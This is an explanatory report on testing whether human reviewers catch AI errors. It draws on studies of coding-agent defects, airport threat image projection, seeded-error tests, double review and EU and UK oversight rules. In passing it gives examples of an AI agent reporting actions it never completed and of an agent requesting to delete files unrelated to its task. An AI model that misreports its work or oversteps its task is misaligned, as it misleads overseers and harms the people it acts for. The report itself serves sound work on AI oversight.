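A full record may still contain evidence of a mistake, as it did in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. But the gap between a mistake and the failure it caused was typically two thirds of the run's length, so a reviewer who started from the final answer would have to read a lot to find the mistake. Placing each of the agent's claims beside any evidence against it could shorten that search, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would use these comparisons.

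### Testing what a coding agent wrote

Programmers have an advantage over most reviewers, because they can run an agent's code and see what it does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants could read the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

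Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far participants got each time.

| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
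| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the remaining two defects without a targeted test, by reading and editing the code.

The biggest drop is between checking something and checking something relevant. In one task, the code had to calculate a customer's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own code, would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. The hard part was thinking of that test, since running it didn't require understanding the code.

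Knowledge of programming seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to check in the second half, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect.

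A visible failure may also prompt closer checking, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the supplied checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence at most. Larger programs would also be harder to check than these short tasks, where success rates ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another.

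### When a reviewer needs other evidence

An explanation helps a reviewer to catch errors only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. Suppose 5% of the bank's recommendations are wrong, and the tool's written reasons sound convincing for 90% of the right recommendations and 85% of the wrong ones. After reading a convincing reason, the officer should think the chance of a mistake is 4.7%. An unconvincing reason raises it only to 7.3%.

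Suppose the tool highlights the clause it relied on, and the clause visibly contradicts the tool's reading in 60% of wrong recommendations and 1% of right ones. An officer who sees a contradiction should conclude that the chance of a mistake is about 76%, which is a good reason to stop and investigate. If there is no contradiction, the chance falls to about 2%.

This leads to a correct override only if the officer reads the clause, knows enough about agency contracts to understand it, and can act on it. Reading it also has to take much less time than assessing the loan from the beginning. The highlighted routes met these conditions in the largest mazes, but the feature weights in the apartment experiments did not show people which cases were unusual.

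Some mistakes leave no trace in the explanation. The reviewer then needs evidence from somewhere else.

| The mistake | What the explanation shows | What would reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The tool treats a gap between contracts as unemployment | A clear reason for the low score | The nurse's contracts, or a call to her |
| An agent records an action it did not complete | A list of completed steps | The basket, file or account itself |
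| A screening tool overlooks a cancer | No mark on the scan | A reading of the scan without the tool |
| Code ignores refunds | Passed checks | A test of a charge with an equal refund |
| A tool scores every agency worker too low | A plausible reason in each file | A comparison of scores and repayments across groups |

Asking the system for a better explanation may not help in these cases. The bank's tool would probably cite the same gap in the payslips, and an agent that has wrongly registered three items as added will report three again. A second AI model could help if it examined the contracts or the basket directly, but not if it only reviewed the first system's account.

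Explanations and independent evidence work best together. An officer who reads a note that the score fell because of a gap from 3 to 24 March knows which two contracts to open. If the contracts are on the same screen, the officer can see within seconds that one job followed the other. If finding them takes ten minutes in another system, a busy officer will probably accept the refusal, and the note will have made it look better founded than it is.

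## How to test whether an overseer can do the job

Even if a bank puts the nurse's contracts beside her score, it won't know whether its officers read the contracts. To find out, it has to decide what would count as a pass and then test the officers.

### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards: the person and the AI together must do better than the AI alone, or they must do no worse than the person would unaided. An arrangement can meet one standard and fail the other. An agency could, for example, test its tool and its reviewers on 1,000 cases with known answers, once with the tool working normally and once with a fault.

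| | Tool alone | Reviewers alone | Together | Better than the tool? | No worse than the reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 50 mistakes | 120 mistakes | 70 mistakes | No | Yes |
| With a fault | 400 mistakes | 120 mistakes | 200 mistakes | Yes | No |

In the heart-sound experiment, participants likewise did worse than the AI while it worked well, and worse than unaided participants once it began to fail.

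Someone who contributes nothing can also pass. In normal operation, a reviewer who accepts every recommendation leaves 50 mistakes, fewer than the 120 that reviewers make alone. When the heart-sound AI was wrong every time, someone guessing would easily have done better than it did.

The right comparison depends on what the organisation would otherwise do. If it would let the tool decide alone, the reviewers have to improve on the tool. If its staff would decide without a tool, they have to do at least as well with it as without it. An agency that keeps reviewers as a safeguard against faults needs to test them with a faulty tool as well as a working one. Each test should record the catch rate and the false override rate separately, because a reviewer who never intervenes can still score well overall.

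### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate that most organisations with a review step already have is a poor substitute for a test, because it is as hard to interpret as VioGén's 5%. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. One reviewer overrides exactly those 50, while another overrides 50 cases at random, which on average corrects 2.5 errors, leaves 47.5 uncorrected and adds 47.5 new ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first reviewer leaves no errors and the second leaves about 95.

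Checking the overrides would quickly expose the second reviewer, whose overrides would nearly all be wrong, but not a third reviewer who overrides only the five most obvious errors. All five of those overrides would be right, and the other 45 errors would be among the cases nobody had a reason to reopen.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Seeded errors avoid this problem because the organisation knows where it put them. Airports have the most experience with this method. Their security screeners search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and bombs, which almost never appear. Many airports therefore use Threat Image Projection (TIP), which works as follows.

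1. The airport keeps a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other banned items, photographed from several angles.
2. Software picks one of these images and inserts it at a random position in the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Airports usually do this to between 1% and 4% of bags.
3. The screener, who has had no warning, presses a button if the bag looks suspicious.
4. A message tells the screener whether the item was fake. If it was, the software removes it and the screener examines the bag again. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.
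5. If the screener lets a fake item through, a message reports the miss and shows the image.
6. The system records the result under the screener's own login.

The European Union's (2015) aviation security rules require threat image projection (TIP) systems to give no hint that a fake image is coming and to be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months. At many European airports, screeners who score below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray screen.

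In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether these scores reflect how well screeners find real banned items. They analysed about 1.2 million fake images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real banned items through in their luggage. Screeners who found more of the fake items were also more likely to find the real ones. A TIP score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a screener's chance of passing from, say, 79% to about 85%.

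An individual's score also depends on luck, since some fake items are much harder to see than others. Reliability measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people. With about 100 fake images per screener it reached 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and that took 214 images on average. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have reliability

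*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

and this formula fitted the airport's data well. Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises it to 0.82.

Most reviewers of AI decisions would take much longer than a screener to build up a score. If a reviewer handles 70 cases a day and 3% of them are seeds, the reviewer will need nearly ten weeks to get through 100 seeds.

### What 40 out of 50 proves

Suppose a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors. The best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, but a different 50 would probably have given a different result. For a share *p* of *n* seeds, a common formula for the 95% interval is

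[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Here the interval is (0.838 ± 0.117) ÷ 1.077, or about 67% to 89%. A colleague who caught 35 of the 50 would have an interval of about 56% to 81%, so the employer couldn't safely say which was better. With 160 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%.

A short test can still reveal a bad failure. If an employer gives 12 well-qualified fictional applicants low scores and the recruiter finds none of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such applicants the recruiter would find runs from 0% to about 24%. Twelve cases are too few to certify a good reviewer, but they are enough to show that this recruiter isn't protecting applicants at the bottom of the list.

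The employer also needs to know the screener's false alarm rate, because a screener who flagged every bag would have a perfect TIP score. The airport's system couldn't measure false alarms. It counted how many real bags screeners rejected, but many of those rejections were for good reasons, such as a bottle of liquid over the limit.

A test for reviewers should include outputs known to be right, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them. If the tool is wrong in 5% of yes-or-no cases and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, the reviewer adds as many errors as they remove when they override 4.2% of right outputs. Suppose the reviewer overrides 3 of 100 right outputs in the test. The 95% confidence interval for their override rate is about 1% to 8%, which includes 4.2%, so the test doesn't show whether they remove more errors than they add. Right outputs are easier to find than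 convincing errors, and an agency can take them from closed cases it has checked.

### When the seeds are too easy

The interval covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for seeds being easier to catch than real errors, which the airport research suggests is common. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests, which was lower than their score on the fake items. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images and judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with an item projected onto loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% of those with an item inside a bag.

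TIP scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real bombs they would find. The covert tests are more realistic, but each screener had only about two and a half in four years, far too few for an individual score. An airport can use the covert tests to find out how much TIP scores, which are based on fake images, overstate the detection rate of its staff as a group.

The same problem could be worse for AI systems. An airport knows what a gun looks like, but a bank that hasn't discovered that its tool misreads gaps between contracts won't know to plant that mistake. It could use real errors found through complaints, but those are only the errors somebody noticed. A better source is a random sample of old cases that experienced staff have decided again from the original evidence, without seeing the tool's answer. Any errors they find can be planted in other reviewers'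 cases.

Seeding also improves the performance it measures, because people are more likely to catch targets that appear more often. Airports use TIP partly for this benefit. But the catch rate may fall once the seeding stops, so an agency can't test its reviewers for a month and assume the result holds for the rest of the year.

### Planting errors without harming anyone

A seeded error in a live case could hurt the person it concerns. If a bank changes the nurse's recommendation from "approve" to "refuse" and the officer misses the error, the nurse must not receive a refusal. TIP handles this by removing the fake item and making the screener look at the bag again. A bank could likewise hold back the decision until the officer has seen the real recommendation, though by then the officer may have formed a view of the nurse. It is safer to use fictional applicants or closed cases with the names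 removed, and to make sure they don't take up a real interview slot or loan.

Fictional cases seeded into the queue take up time that reviewers could spend on real people who are waiting. Two a day, at six minutes each, take a reviewer about 12 minutes. That seems reasonable in recruitment, but in an office that assesses reports of violence, it may be better to run the test outside the live queue.

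Reviewers should know that the employer plants errors, though not when. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that TIP was monitoring them. But people who know about planted errors may start looking for the test instead of the danger. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake item. If an AI system is wrong 1% of the time and the employer plants errors in another 3% of cases, about three of every four errors a reviewer sees are planted. A reviewer who sees something strange might then reject it as an obvious test and never report the fault behind it.

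Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores, which is hard to defend when the scores are unreliable. In the last six months of Buser's data, screeners had become so good at finding the fake items that each would have needed to see 324 images for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 82% had seen fewer. If an employer counts only the AI errors that reviewers catch, reviewers can protect themselves by overriding the AI more often, even when it is right.

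### What other checks can add

Tests with seeded errors suit reviewers who judge one case at a time. They are less suited to supervisors who have to notice a trend or stop a system in time, and they don't show why someone missed an error.

| Check | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator exercise | How people detect and handle a staged fault | Lapses of attention on an ordinary day |
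| Workload questionnaire | How demanding the work feels | Whether people catch errors |
| Situation-awareness probe | Whether people know what is happening | Whether they would act on it |
| Independent double review | Errors that one reviewer catches and another doesn't | Errors that both miss |
| Sampling after decisions | Real errors that got through | Harm done before the check |

In a simulator exercise, an employer could run a copy of its ranking tool with a fault that gives scanned CVs low scores, and count how many applicants the tool rejects before the supervisor stops it. For someone who approves an AI agent's actions, the exercise could include a request to delete files unrelated to the task. Simulation is the only safe way to practise for a serious failure. But people in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they will probably respond faster than they would at work after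 three months without a fault.

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which the American space agency developed in the 1980s. People rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. An employer can use high ratings to spot a caseload that is too heavy before mistakes come to light. Low ratings are harder to interpret, since someone who just clicks "accept" all day would also find the work easy. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study in which screeners looked at X-ray images for up to an hour at a time. When images came quickly, they found fewer of the fake items as the session went on. Yet those who worked longer sessions did not report more distress, so asking them how they felt might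 not have revealed the decline.

Situation-awareness probes test knowledge directly. In a common version, the researcher freezes a simulation, blanks the screens and asks the participant what was happening. A supervisor of the ranking tool might have to say which applicants' scores had fallen in the past hour. Someone who can't answer is unlikely to intervene in time, though a correct answer doesn't show that they have the authority or nerve to do so. The questions can also draw people's attention to things they would otherwise have ignored. The EDPS recommends short checks of this kind during the working day, using simulated anomalies or quick questions about a scenario.

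Double review can estimate a catch rate without planting anything, provided that neither reviewer sees the other's answers. Suppose reviewer A correctly overrides 30 errors, reviewer B correctly overrides 24, and 18 of these are the same. A therefore caught 18 of B's 24, or 75%. If A is equally good at finding the errors that B missed, the total number of errors is about

30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40.

Together, the two reviewers found 36 of an estimated 40 errors, which leaves about four. But some errors may be invisible to both, perhaps because neither reviewer can see the contracts. If there are ten of those, the real total is 50 and A's catch rate is 60% rather than 75%. This method will overestimate the catch rates of two reviewers who have the same screen and the same training.

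Sampling finds errors as they occur in practice, but it takes a lot of work when they are rare. If a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches 40 without any false overrides, ten errors remain among the 960 accepted cases. A random sample of 100 accepted cases would contain about one of them on average, and has about a one in three chance of containing none. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This finds more errors for the same effort, but the agency must adjust for the uneven sampling when it calculates an overall rate.

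### Whether anyone has to measure

Airport screening shows that a law can provide for measuring how well individuals catch errors. The European Union rules also require national authorities to check regularly that threat image projection (TIP) images are realistic and up to date. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act don't require anyone to measure an overseer's catch rate.

Harmonised standards could add such a requirement, but the relevant one isn't finished. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), the draft prEN 18229-1, which covers logging and human oversight, was out for public consultation until 20 August 2026. The text can still change, so providers can't yet rely on it to determine whether or how they must test overseers.

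British guidance is more specific. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit advice on AI, expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and report test results to senior management. It also expects a test plan with a sample size and target accuracy rates, but these targets apply to the AI system's outputs, not to the reviewers. Its closest equivalent to seeded errors is "mystery shopping", an optional check in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to test whether its reviewers' input is meaningful. The EDPS goes further by recommending regular external audits of how operators work and presenting TIP as a model, but its paper is not binding.

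Even when authorities test people, the public may not see the results. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's auditors on covert tests at American airports, leaves out the results because the government considers them classified or sensitive. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a later audit, also classified, in which investigators tried to get simulated weapons and explosives past screeners. Secrecy makes some sense here because a published miss rate could help an attacker, but an employer or a benefits agency would find it harder to justify.

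The published catch rates for people who review AI decisions mostly come from researchers. Allegheny's 43% is one of the few from real work. Any agency that discovers a fault in its tool and has kept its records can produce a similar figure. It can rerun the affected cases with the fault corrected, see which outputs change, and count how many of the original wrong outputs its reviewers overrode at the time.
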